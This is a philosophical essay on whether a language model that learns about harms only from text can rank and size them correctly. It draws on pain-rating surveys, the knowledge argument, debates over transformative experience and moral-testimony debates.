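# Can a system that learned of harms only from testimony weigh them correctly?

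## What weighing a harm involves, and what a model trained on text has to go on

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and most of what it contains about the world comes from the writing it is trained on. Pain, grief and injury enter that writing through people who suffered them, and also through statistics, case notes and stories by people who mostly did not. Testimony is whatever someone learns from the word of others, spoken or written. Acquaintance, by contrast, is the direct awareness of an experience that comes from having it. People now bring language models questions that require weighing one harm against another. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, because judgement allows a model to weigh competing considerations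 in situations that no rule was written for. Can a system with no acquaintance with most harms weigh them correctly?

One harm a reader might learn about from text is the shooting of John Owens, a video producer, in downtown Detroit. Deadline Detroit's *I was shot in downtown Detroit this is what it felt like* quotes his description of "an intense burning" that "electrified my body" and lasted almost a week, "a living nightmare". He then needed surgery, rehabilitation and wheelchairs, and his medical care cost more than half a million dollars.

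The other harm comes from a clinical report, *Extremely low dose norepinephrine in treatment of refractory chronic cluster headache* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 43-year-old man with pressure and soreness around both eyes. He had cluster headache, a disorder of repeated attacks of pain around the eye, in a form that resisted the usual drugs. The attacks came five to eight times a day and lasted one to three hours each, so he was in pain for at least five hours a day and, at the top of both ranges, for all twenty-four. He was taking more than twenty painkiller tablets a day, with little relief.

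People who have had both a cluster headache and a gunshot wound tend to rate the headache as more painful, though anyone going by the wording of descriptions would probably rank the gunshot wound first. In *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions*, Burish and colleagues (2021) asked 1,604 people with cluster headache to rate their attacks from 0 to 10, along with any other pains on a list that they had experienced. The attacks averaged 9.7, against 7.2 for labour and 6.9 for kidney stones. Twenty-five respondents had also had a gunshot wound and rated it 6.0 on average, according to *Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain from cluster headaches*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that draws on the same survey. That group is small, gunshot wounds vary enormously, and everyone in the sample was there because of their headaches, but the ratings are still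 much better evidence than the adjectives used to describe each pain.

It is also evidence about pain at its worst, which is only part of severity, meaning how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it, given its intensity, duration and consequences. Semenza, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Health Challenges, Healthcare Needs, and Barriers to Care*, surveyed 107 people who had survived a shooting. About two thirds said that pain kept them, to at least a moderate degree, from doing what they needed to do, and nearly 60% needed at least a moderate amount of medical treatment to function from day to day. A local violence-prevention organisation recruited them, and most were very poor, so other survivors may fare better. The headache probably causes worse pain at its peak, but the gunshot wound may well cause more lasting disability, and anyone ranking the two overall has to decide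 how much disability outweighs how much pain.

### Four abilities

A judge of harms might be able to do four different things. The least demanding is recognition, which means knowing that something like a gunshot wound is bad at all. Ranking means putting harms in order, and sizing means saying how much worse one harm is than another. The fourth is being moved, which means feeling pity or horror on hearing of a harm.

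Two patients' reports in *Cluster headache versus labor* (Sharaf and Ali, 2025) show that people can agree on which of two pains is worse without agreeing on how much worse it is. One patient had a cluster attack during active labour and judged the headache much worse. Her ranking is unusually good evidence because she felt both pains at once and did not have to rely on memory. The other deliberately gave birth without an epidural to see how labour compared, and said she would rather give birth sixteen times in one day than have the headache, which gives an exchange rate between the two pains. The survey averages for headache and labour, 9.7 and 7.2, put them in the same order, but their ratio is only about 1.3. The second patient may have been exaggerating, but the survey may also understate the difference, because its scale stops at 10, 72% of respondents rated their headache 10, and nobody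 has shown that the step from 7 to 8 is as big as the step from 9 to 10.

Weighing harms against each other or against benefits requires knowing how large they are, not just which is worse. A clinic that can afford to treat either one patient with cluster headache or several with kidney stones needs to know whether one headache patient counts for two kidney-stone patients or for ten.

Being moved by a harm is different from judging it well. A surgeon at the end of a long shift may feel very little and still triage well, and a reader in tears over one news story may be a poor judge of where the next pound should go. Some philosophers think that nobody can know suffering without having felt it, in which case these abilities are less separable than they look. But current models plainly recognise harms, and researchers can test how well they rank harms and judge their size without first deciding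 what the models feel. Whether testimony is enough is mainly a question about ranking and sizing.

### How developers train a model, and on what

In the first stage of training, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). After "The study found that", for instance, a model might give "participants" a probability of 8% and "women" 6%. The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. This needs no human labelling, even over trillions of tokens, because the text already contains the correct next token.

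A model trained on text learns how people continue a sentence such as "the pain was so bad that", but it gets no separate signal about how bad the pain was. Anything it learns about severity has to come from patterns in what people write.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. To get an assistant, developers train it further. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes instruction tuning, where the examples include a written description of the task as well as inputs and outputs, from preference tuning, which rewards the model for the kind of answers people prefer. Here, "instruction-tuned model" means a model that has gone through either or both. This further training affects how to read a severity rating, because an instruction-tuned model's rating draws on both what people wrote about the harm and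 what people liked an assistant to say.

"Only from testimony" needs qualifying, because much of the text is not a sufferer's report. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 formats, including academic writing, tutorials and question-and-answer forums. According to Barolo, developers add digitised books, academic papers and encyclopaedia articles to the web text. A novelist who describes a burn may never have had one, and a charity appeal describes a famine to raise money. But the academic writing also includes surveys like the one by Burish and colleagues, which pools reports from 1,604 sufferers, a range of experience that no single sufferer has first-hand. The written record also describes some harms far more often than others.

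Some of the training text has no human author. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model with public training data, including machine-written material mixed into a late training stage of 100 billion tokens. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it has trained models on machine-written stories about AIs behaving admirably, and on chats in which a model advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. If this material is testimony about harm, it is hearsay, because the program that wrote it learned from other people's words. Many models also train on images, audio and video, as Barolo notes. A photograph of a burn shows the damage to the skin, which helps in judging the burn's consequences but much less in judging what it feels like.

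Whether models have experiences of their own is also unsettled. *The Pain Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that responds strongly to insults aimed at the model. In 22 to 24 of 25 models, depending on the type of insult, the response was weaker when users aimed the same insults at themselves, so the wording alone cannot explain it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers artificially strengthened a pain direction inside two models. The models did not report pain, however the researchers phrased the question, although strengthening directions for things like the ocean or bread made the matching words appear in their output. The lack of reports could mean that the models feel nothing, that they cannot report pain they feel, or that the direction tracks something other than pain. Whether models have experiences matters little here, because even a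 model that had them would never have felt a bodily pain such as passing a kidney stone.

### Four standards for "correctly"

Calibration, as used here, is how well a judge's severity ratings fit a stated standard across many harms. So somebody has to state the standard, and there are four plausible ones:

- Public agreement: the ratings match those of the general public.
- Sufferer agreement: the ratings match those of people who have lived through the harm.
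- Stability: the ratings stay put when the wording changes and the facts do not.
- Scope sensitivity: the ratings respond to how many people suffer, for how long and how intensely.

Measuring a model's agreement with the public or with sufferers requires human answers for comparison. Checking its stability and scope sensitivity requires only the model's answers, which makes these checks easy to run but also makes each one weak on its own. For example, a model that rated every harm 5 out of 10 would be perfectly stable.

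The standards can also contradict each other, as they have for decades in health policy. Officials who compare treatments need a number for how bad a state of health is, and they can get it from members of the public, who imagine the state from a description, or from patients who are in it. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* (Powell, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that the two methods give different answers. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews 82 articles that argue for one side or the other. Patients know what the state is like, while healthy people tend to focus on what someone would lose and forget that people adapt. For example, a cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair sport. Defenders of public values reply that adaptation distorts patients' answers, and that the people who pay for health care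 should decide. England's health-technology agency, NICE, recommends public values and its Swedish counterpart, TLV, prefers those of patients, so a model that matched the English values would be miscalibrated by the Swedish standard.

Sufferer agreement and scope sensitivity can also conflict. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* recounts an experiment in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, though less so. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some extra. Memory of pain seems to depend on the worst moment and the last one. *Mental effort and discomfort* describes the same pattern in patients recalling a colonoscopy, who do not add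 up the pain they reported minute by minute. A model cannot both agree with most of the people in the water experiment that the shorter trial was worse and be sensitive to duration, which would require it to rate the longer trial as worse.

One could argue that the memory is part of the harm, and that a pain that ends gently really does leave someone better off. This would reduce the conflict for a half-minute of cold water, but it seems much less convincing for a year of cluster headache.

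### A simple model of a severity rating

Stability is the standard that experiments on language models can test most directly. It concerns vivid wording, which describes a harm in concrete, emotional or story-like terms rather than abstract, clinical or statistical ones. *Non-Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a treatment guideline, uses both kinds of description within two paragraphs. It opens with a patient named Thomas, who asks the reader to imagine someone "stabbing a knife in your eye and turning it for hours". It then gives the diagnostic definition, which includes one-sided pain around the eye for 15 minutes to 3 hours, up to eight times a day.

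A simple formula makes it possible to say what should happen to a rating between the two:

rating = a + b × severity + c × vividness

Here a is the starting level of the scale, b is how far the rating rises for each extra point of true severity, and c is how far it rises for each extra point of vividness with severity held fixed. When the vivid words add no information, c should be zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that severity and vividness each run from 0 to 10 and a judge has a = 1, b = 0.6 and c = 0.3. The judge gets a vivid account of one harm and a plain account of a worse one.

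| Harm | Severity | Vividness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder, told vividly | 6 | 9 | 1 + 3.6 + 2.7 = 7.3 |
| Worse, told plainly | 8 | 1 | 1 + 4.8 + 0.3 = 6.1 |

The milder harm scores higher because c × the difference in vividness (0.3 × 8 = 2.4) exceeds b × the difference in severity (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). With that gap in vividness, the judge would rank the harms wrongly whenever their severity differed by less than four points. If both harms are described plainly, at vividness 1, the same judge ranks them correctly, giving the more severe harm 6.1 and the milder one 4.9.

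Reducing c to 0.1 changes the ratings to 5.5 for the milder harm and 5.9 for the worse one. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.4. A modest influence from vivid wording can therefore distort estimates of how bad each harm is without changing their order, and a test that only checks which of two harms is rated worse will miss the distortion.

The condition about information is harder to meet than it looks. The guideline's version of the definition gives no intensity for the pain, whereas the criteria that Zhou and colleagues reproduce specify "severe or very severe". A reader who has only the guideline's version learns something about intensity from Thomas's knife, and should raise the rating. Even where the words add no explicit fact, vividness might be a fair clue to severity if people tend to write more vividly about worse things. A positive c is clearly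 a mistake only when the description already gives the intensity, duration and consequences, because vividness is then no longer a clue.

Few natural rewordings isolate c that cleanly. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one rewording of Chinese news headlines raised models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale, but it combined emotional wording with an approximate quantity, so the shift is not an estimate of c alone. Even a clean estimate of c would not show whether vivid wording puts harms in the wrong order. That depends on c relative to b, so an experiment has to vary how bad the harms are as well as how they are described.

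## The argument that suffering must be felt to be weighed

An experiment can only test how a judge responds to severity if the judge has some way of finding out how severe a harm is. One line of thought in philosophy holds that nobody can find this out about a harm they have never felt. Directed at a language model, the argument goes:

1. How much a harm counts depends on how bad it feels.
2. Only acquaintance with a harm reveals how bad it feels.
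3. A system that learned only from text has no acquaintance with any harm.
4. So that system cannot know how much a harm counts, and cannot weigh it.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, since weighing harms requires knowing how much each one counts. Philosophers mostly dispute whether acquaintance is the only way to learn how bad a harm feels. Both of the other premises need qualifying, though they sound like common sense.

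### How much of a harm is the feeling

Someone who dies in their sleep at thirty feels nothing, but most people would call the death far worse than a broken arm. Lee argues in *Metaethical Experientialism* that how an experience feels explains at least some of the facts about how good or bad it is, but leaves open whether things other than experiences can be good or bad too. So the first premise holds at best for the part of a harm's severity that consists of feeling. Feeling contributes nothing to the severity of a painless death, but it makes up a very large part of the severity of a cluster headache, so most of the argument still applies there.

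Philosophers also disagree about whether pain is bad because of how it feels or because the person in pain dislikes it. People with pain asymbolia, a neurological disorder, report pains that do not hurt, so the sensation may be able to occur without the dislike. A common view is that a pain nobody dislikes is not bad in itself, and some philosophers conclude that dislike must be what makes pain bad. Kahane replies in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that this does not follow, since pain could still be bad because of how it feels.

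Lee reaches a similar position by asking how the hurting and the dislike are related. If people dislike pain because it hurts, then the hurting explains why pain is bad. If pain hurts because people dislike it, the hurting can still be what makes it bad. The remaining possibility is that the two are independent, so that someone could have exactly the experience of being tortured without disliking it. Lee finds this very hard to imagine and, so far as it can be imagined, finds it very hard to believe that the experience would not be bad for that person.

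The answer affects how much a system can learn about harms from testimony. If pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes it, the size of the harm is roughly how strongly they want it to stop, and what they would give up to stop it measures the harm almost directly. If pain is bad because of how it feels, what they would give up is only evidence of the harm's size. That evidence may be good enough, just as doctors rely on a thermometer reading even though it is only evidence of a fever.

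### What a first pain teaches

The idea that experience gives a special kind of knowledge goes back at least to Bertrand Russell, who in 1911 distinguished knowing truths about a thing from being acquainted with it. Atiq's *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue* describes a recent revival of this idea. On this view, someone with a dull headache is directly aware of it, and that awareness is a kind of knowledge beyond any beliefs about the headache or skill in dealing with it. The felt pain can then serve as evidence that pain is bad. If this is right, sufferers have evidence that readers of their descriptions lack, though those readers may still have other evidence.

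In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns something. Jackson concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones, though he later changed his mind. *Can Neuroscientists Test a New Physicalist Mind/Body View* objects that the argument works only if knowing what an experience is like falls outside physical knowledge to begin with. We don't need to settle the dispute about physicalism here, because the question about weighing harms depends on what kind of thing Mary gains.

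*Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983) argues that someone who has an experience for the first time gains abilities and no information. Lewis's example is Vegemite, a yeast spread. Someone who has tasted it can recognise the taste, imagine it, and so predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lessons cannot give anyone these abilities. Lewis then imagines a device with two faculties. One stores and reasons about whatever information people give it. The other makes a template of each pattern it meets and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. Lewis holds that a device with a full description of a pattern it has never met lacks an ability and not information, or rather that it lacks the information "in usable form".

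Whether the information is usable depends on the task. A person might compare two pains by imagining each and noticing which they would do more to escape. A device with no template for either pain cannot do that, but it can work out the answer from a record of what thousands of sufferers did to escape each one.

Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, defends Jackson against Lewis's reply. Nanay, in *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, finds serious problems with the existing versions of that reply and proposes a different ability, telling an experience, had or imagined, apart from any other. On this version, someone who had never felt pain could not tell an imagined kidney stone from imagined labour. They could still know which was worse, just as someone who cannot tell two wines apart can know which is more expensive.

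In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2009) asks Jackson's question about value instead of colour. He argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad or of what there is reason to do. He argues against internalism, which ties a person's reasons to what that person already cares about, because he thinks it cannot explain this new knowledge. Lee cites the same paper for the claim that anyone who does not know how pain feels is not in a position to know that it is bad. This claim is very close to the argument's second premise. A few people are born unable to feel pain, so the case is not purely imaginary.

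It is also possible that a first experience adds something other than knowledge. *Types of Consciousness* suggests that Mary's first sight of red has emotional and aesthetic value for her, and that this explains why it seems so significant. The possible answers have different consequences for a judge who has only testimony:

| What a first pain adds | Ranking harms from testimony | Judging their size from testimony |
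|---|---|---|
| A fact about how pain feels | Possible, because which pain is worse is a separate fact that sufferers can state | Possible if sufferers can also state how much worse |
| A fact about how bad pain is | Possible, but only on trust | Doubtful if each pain teaches its own badness |
| Abilities to imagine and recognise pain | Possible, but not by imagining the pains | Possible by inference from what sufferers choose |
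| Direct awareness of the pain | Possible, with one kind of evidence missing | Possible, with one kind of evidence missing |
| Something valuable that is not knowledge | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Of the answers, Kahane's poses the most serious challenge to sizing. Before her first pain, the person in his example could have heard from everyone she knew that pain is bad, and could have watched them pay for anaesthetics. It would be odd to say that she had no idea it was bad, even if she did not understand why. Some philosophers doubt that anyone should take a value judgement on another person's word, but that doubt also applies to people who have felt pain. Suppose that Kahane is right anyway, and that her first pain is a stubbed toe. She would then know that pain is bad, and roughly how bad a stubbed toe is, but she would still have no idea how much worse a cluster headache is than a kidney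 stone.

The argument rules out using testimony to judge how bad a pain is only if it requires a judge to have felt every pain being weighed. By that standard, the patients surveyed by Burish and colleagues could weigh cluster headache, but most of their doctors could not.

Lee gives only limited support to the claim that suffering must be felt to be weighed. Lee holds that knowing what an experience is like puts someone in a position to know, at least approximately, how good or bad it is. This makes felt experience sufficient for that knowledge but does not show that it is necessary. Lee adds that a purely functional concept of pain, one that gives no knowledge of how pain feels, would arguably not let anyone know a priori (without relying on evidence) that pain is bad. This limit does not apply to someone reading a survey of patients, who is relying on evidence.

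### Similar experiences

People behave as though testimony can teach them something about experiences they have not had. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, points to *What It Is Like to Go to War*, which the veteran Karl Marlantes wrote partly for politicians who might send others to fight. Cath also discusses Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has interviewed hundreds of veterans but has never been to war. It seems that her interviews taught her something about what war is like, but not exactly what it is like.

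Cath's solution distinguishes three standards of knowledge. Gold-standard knowledge of how war feels comes from having been to war. Silver-standard knowledge comes from other experiences that feel similar in some respects. An ambulance officer who has faced badly injured and sometimes violent people might learn from veterans which of those moments resemble combat, and use them as samples of how combat feels. Silver-standard knowledge comes in degrees, depending on how close the resemblance is. Bronze-standard knowledge consists of truths about how war feels, held without having had either kind of experience.

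This accounts for the doctors, because a neurologist who has had migraines has a sample to work from. It also suggests a weaker and more plausible version of the argument, in which weighing a harm requires at least silver-standard knowledge of it. A language model with no experiences would not meet that requirement, because it would have only bronze-standard knowledge.

But a judge with silver may not always do better than a judge with bronze. Cath notes that one person can know more about an experience than another either by having better access to the same truths or by knowing more of them. Someone who has studied both soldiers' guilt and their elation in combat knows more about war than someone who has studied only the guilt. A wide range of reports might be more useful than one good sample for judging how bad war is across thousands of soldiers.

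A limited experience of suffering can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts Nomy Arpaly's argument that people overestimate how well they can imagine things and then reject testimony that would have corrected them. Her example is a family that does not believe a depressed relative's reports. The family members have presumably all been sad, and may well think they therefore know what depression is like.

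### Judges who have felt both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that the only way to find out which of two pains is more acute is "the general suffrage of those who are familiar with both". The woman who had a cluster attack during labour is a competent judge in Mill's sense, and so are the twenty-five people in the headache survey who had also had a gunshot wound.

People who think that only the experienced can judge often start from Mill's view that the competent judges of two pains are those who have felt both. But once those judges have ranked the pains, anyone can use the ranking, whether or not they have felt the pains themselves.

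Memory distorts duration, which weakens Mill's method for everyone who relies on it, because competent judges usually compare a present experience with a remembered one, or two remembered ones. The volunteers who put a hand in cold water had experienced both trials, and most chose to repeat the one with more pain. Judges' votes also rank experiences without measuring how much better one is than another, although Mill hints at a way to measure this. He counts one pleasure as higher in quality than another if competent judges would not give it up for any quantity of the other, which amounts to an infinite exchange rate between the two.

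In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare claims that anyone who fully represents another person's suffering will want, just as strongly as the sufferer does, not to suffer like that if they were in the sufferer's place. In one of his examples, a driver wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. A driver who fully grasps how much the owner minds having it moved will want, equally strongly, that it not be moved if they were the owner. The driver can then weigh this preference against the wish to park, as they would any two wishes of their own.

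If Hare is right, a judge with no preferences at all could not fully represent suffering. But he requires only a matching preference, so the driver does not have to feel the owner's annoyance. People also seem able to know about suffering without having a preference of the right strength. A smoker who nursed a parent through lung cancer may know very well what it involves and still care too little about avoiding it. Hare could reply that the smoker is not representing the cancer fully, but this risks defining "fully" as "in a way that produces the preference", which would make his claim true by definition.

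Atiq argues that anyone acquainted with another person's suffering would necessarily be motivated to relieve it, so indifference to suffering is a form of ignorance. But Atiq also holds that nobody can be directly acquainted with another person's suffering, because each pain belongs to the one who has it. Empathic distress only approximates such acquaintance. If weighing suffering required acquaintance with that particular suffering, no human could weigh anyone else's.

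### Choosing an experience one has never had

L. A. Paul has made the best-known recent case that people cannot judge the value of what they have not experienced. A transformative experience, in her sense, teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include losing a loved one, going to war and facing a serious illness, so the category covers some of the worst harms.

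In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that it is not rational to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Standard decision theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Someone who has never been a parent does not know what parenthood is like and so, Paul argues, cannot assign it a value "with any degree of accuracy at all" to use in this calculation. If this applied to harms, nobody could estimate how bad bereavement is before being bereaved.

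Cath thinks that the argument changes the meaning of "know what it is like" halfway through. Only parents have gold-standard knowledge of parenthood, but people don't seem to need it to put an approximate value on being a parent, since babysitting and raising younger siblings share some of what parenthood feels like. If the phrase instead means silver-standard knowledge, which people can get from such similar experiences, it is plausible that they need it to value parenthood, but people without children can have it too. Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, reaches a similar conclusion from facts that people can learn without experiencing them. New parents typically lose sleep and money, and many people know what both losses are like.

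These replies still rely on some related experience. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) offers one that does not. It imagines a mystery box where everyone who looks inside has a positive experience, but no one can describe it. Someone who has never looked can reasonably expect to enjoy it without any idea what it is like. If the box left everyone distressed instead, an outsider would have equally good reason to expect distress. If people also said what they would pay to avoid a second look, the outsider could begin to estimate how bad the experience was.

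Paul replies that people who rely on others' reports are not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that a decision this personal should rest on values they assign for themselves. That may be a good reason not to rely on a survey when deciding whether to have a child. It has little force for someone dividing a clinic's budget between patients, because the values that matter there are the patients' own.

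Sarah Moss raises a different difficulty, which does apply to harms. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or who has not decided, cannot apply the 50% figure to herself. Similarly, an average severity rating for gunshot wounds may be badly wrong for a particular patient, and a judge who knows only the average may not know which details matter. This limits what a judge can learn about individuals from testimony, though someone who had survived one gunshot wound would be generalising from a much smaller sample.

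### Whether a language model lacks acquaintance

Fluent talk about pain does not show that a model has felt any. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) applies Jackson's argument to models: they can describe themselves as conscious because the concept is in their training text, and knowing about an experience may be different from having it. The paper suggests testing whether signs of consciousness remain in WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, where the text is mostly factual. This would be difficult because WikiBERT's design does not allow it to answer prompts or write new text. Even if the signs disappeared, that would show only that a model's claims to be conscious are poor evidence, not that the model had no experiences.

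Evidence from inside models does not settle the matter either. *The Pain Axis* distinguishes the pain-like states it measures from suffering, which plausibly requires consciousness, and takes no position on whether models can suffer. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, models that did not report an injected pain state still behaved differently because of it, and a model could be trained to name the state without error.

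On Lewis's account, knowing what a state is like consists of several abilities, including recognising the state when it recurs. A model that has learned to name an injected state has something like that ability for that state. But this doesn't show that the state is pain, let alone that it feels like a kidney stone. So the third premise probably still holds for bodily pains.

### What words can pass on

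Even if a model has never felt anything and no description can convey how a pain feels, descriptions can still convey how pains compare. Mary could learn in her black-and-white room that orange looks more like red than like green, because people who see colours can tell her so. Similarly, sufferers can say which of two pains is worse and what they would give up to avoid each one. The patient who would rather give birth sixteen times in a day than have another cluster headache made such a comparison.

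Comparisons of this kind can show how much worse one pain is than another, as well as which is worse, and a patient can report them in writing. Let no pain be 0 and an hour of cluster headache be 100. Suppose a patient who has had all three pains finds an hour of labour for certain exactly as bad as a 40% chance of an hour of cluster headache, and an hour of kidney stone for certain exactly as bad as a 30% chance. If the patient has no special dislike of risk, labour scores 0.4 × 100 = 40 and the kidney stone scores 30, so labour is a third worse.

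If every pain this patient feels were twice as intense, with all the comparisons unchanged, the patient would write the same email. A reader who had never felt pain could not tell the two situations apart, but would not need to when choosing between the patient's own pains, because labour would still be a third worse than the stone. The same is true of choices between pain and money or years of life, provided the patient has said how those compare too.

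Suppose a second patient gives the same answers as the first but feels everything three times as intensely. On a common scale, the second patient's headache is 300 and labour is 120, which fits the reported trade-off, since 0.4 × 300 = 120. The second patient's labour is therefore worse than the first patient's headache, which is 100, but anyone going by the emails would rate the labour at only 40. Each patient's choices fix that patient's scale only up to a multiplier, and comparing the two patients requires knowing the multiplier.

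Economists have worried about this since at least 1871, when William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might, for all anyone knew, be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. Comparing two people's scales requires some point or interval that has the same value for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's "matching intervals" solution as an attempt to scale different utility functions to each other. One matching interval would be enough. If an hour of kidney stone were equally bad for both patients, every other interval on their scales could be compared. But neither patient's choices can show that it is equally bad, so someone has to assume it.

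Humans are in the same position, because each of them has only their own scale. Someone who has had a cluster headache can compare it with the other pains in their life, but can't learn from it whether a neighbour feels pain three times as strongly. Mill's competent judges have the same problem, since each compares two pains on a private scale before voting. Pettigrew developed his proposal for the stages of a single life, where a person's preferences before and after a transformative experience may need scaling to each other. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic, for example, may not have one fixed scale even for their own welfare.

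In practice, people assume that others with similar bodies, in similar situations, feel roughly what they would feel. Cath borrows an example from Kendall Walton in which Emily imagines being in a cave that Oscar is exploring, begins to panic, and judges that Oscar feels "like this". Her panic gives her a sample of the feeling, but she only assumes that Oscar's panic is as strong as hers. A judge that has never panicked can similarly assume that people who describe and avoid caves in similar ways panic to a similar degree, and this assumption will be right or wrong in the same cases as Emily's.

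Having felt pain still helps in some ways, because the comparisons that sufferers report do not cover everything. Infants report nothing, and few people have had both of any two rare diseases, so a judge who relies on testimony often has to compare two harms through a chain of others. If each comparison could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, a chain of three comparisons could be wrong by a factor of about 3.4. Someone with some relevant experience may be able to skip the chain and imagine the two harms directly, though perhaps not very accurately.

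Experience also helps people notice exaggeration. Someone who has passed a kidney stone can read an overwrought account of one and think the pain was not that bad. A system that has never felt pain can only compare the account with other accounts, so if people habitually exaggerate one kind of harm, reading more of them will not reveal the mistake.

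## Whether moral views can rest on other people's word

Text about harms includes both reports of what a harm was like and claims about how much it matters. The patient who would rather give birth sixteen times in a day than have another cluster headache was reporting a preference. Someone who writes that a clinic should treat that patient before two people with kidney stones is making a moral judgment. Only the second statement is moral testimony, meaning someone's word that an act or state is right, wrong, good or bad. Some sentences combine a report with a moral judgment, such as "nobody should have to go through what I went through".

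Language models are trained on both kinds of claim. Court judgments, sermons and newspaper columns are full of verdicts, and preference tuning probably adds more, because people who choose between answers to a moral question are in effect giving a verdict.

Philosophers who distrust moral testimony usually accept testimony about plain facts. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, separates pure deference from impure deference, in which someone relies on another person's moral view only because that person knows many more of the plain facts. When a neurologist who has seen hundreds of cluster headache attacks says they need urgent treatment, a hospital manager who accepts this view for that reason defers impurely. The dispute is about pure deference, where the hearer has the facts and takes someone else's word for the moral conclusion. So even if the critics are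 right, a judge can still rely on sufferers' comparisons of their own pains. The judge has less justification for taking someone's word on how much disability outweighs a given amount of pain.

### What seems wrong with deferring

Pessimists about moral testimony think there is something wrong with forming moral beliefs on another person's word, even when that person is trustworthy. Optimists see no special problem. The philosopher Alison Hills, a pessimist, illustrates the view with an invented character, Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Rather than think about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Robert Howell, another pessimist, imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question a user types in, much as chatbots now do.

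Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested whether other people share the unease about moral deference. In the first study, 451 people in the United States read that Eleanor became a vegetarian either on her friend's word or after thinking it through. They rated their feelings about her from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), averaging 2.86 if she deferred and 3.60 if she thought for herself (d = 0.83). A follow-up with 901 people added a version in which the friend tells Eleanor how to cook meat. Deferring about cooking did not change how people felt about her, but deferring about morality lowered their ratings from 4.81 to 4.11 on a seven-point scale.

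Both ratings of the deferring Eleanor are close to neutral, so people seem to have been lukewarm about her rather than disapproving. The comparison with cooking is also flawed, because only the moral version has Eleanor ask her friend "rather than thinking further", so some of the difference may be a reaction to laziness.

Robert Hopkins, who named the two camps, divides pessimists by what they think goes wrong. Some hold that testimony never makes moral knowledge available, so Eleanor does not know that eating meat is wrong. Others hold that she could know it, but that a further norm forbids her to use knowledge she got this way. Hopkins thinks the second view is the stronger form of pessimism. It also threatens a judge of harms much less, because a severity rating can be accurate even if the judge should not have formed it that way.

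The best-known version of this view, in Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013), treats understanding why something is wrong as a set of abilities, including the ability to explain why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about similar cases. Even if Eleanor's friend adds that modern farming is cruel, Eleanor still cannot work out what follows for fish, or for animals that farmers treat well. Hills thinks that people develop these abilities through practice, the way they learn to ride a bicycle, and that testimony does not usually pass them on.

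Hills argues that understanding matters because it lets people judge new cases correctly and do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone said to does the right thing without responding to what makes it right. Patients in a clinic might not care whether the person setting priorities acts for the right reasons, but they would care if that person could not handle a case nobody had ruled on before.

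### Fileva's objections and her alternative

Fileva is a moderate pessimist about moral deference, but she rejects the explanation that its problem is a lack of understanding, along with three other explanations. Her main objection is that people also form moral views from gut feeling, and hardly anyone minds. For example, most people think killing one person to save several is acceptable in some versions of the trolley problem but not in others, and they cannot say why. If a lack of understanding were the problem with deference, these judgements should seem just as suspect.

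Hills could reply that a good gut feeling is a response to the particular case, so unlike Eleanor's borrowed belief, it can extend to new cases even if the person who has it can't explain it.

Other pessimists think the problem is a lack of emotion. *Internalism and pessimism* defends a version of this view, on which testimony may pass on knowledge but cannot warrant moral emotions. Fileva replies that someone can judge a calamity in a distant country to be terrible without being distraught about it, and nobody thinks the judgement improper. This reply fits the distinction between judging a harm well and being moved by it.

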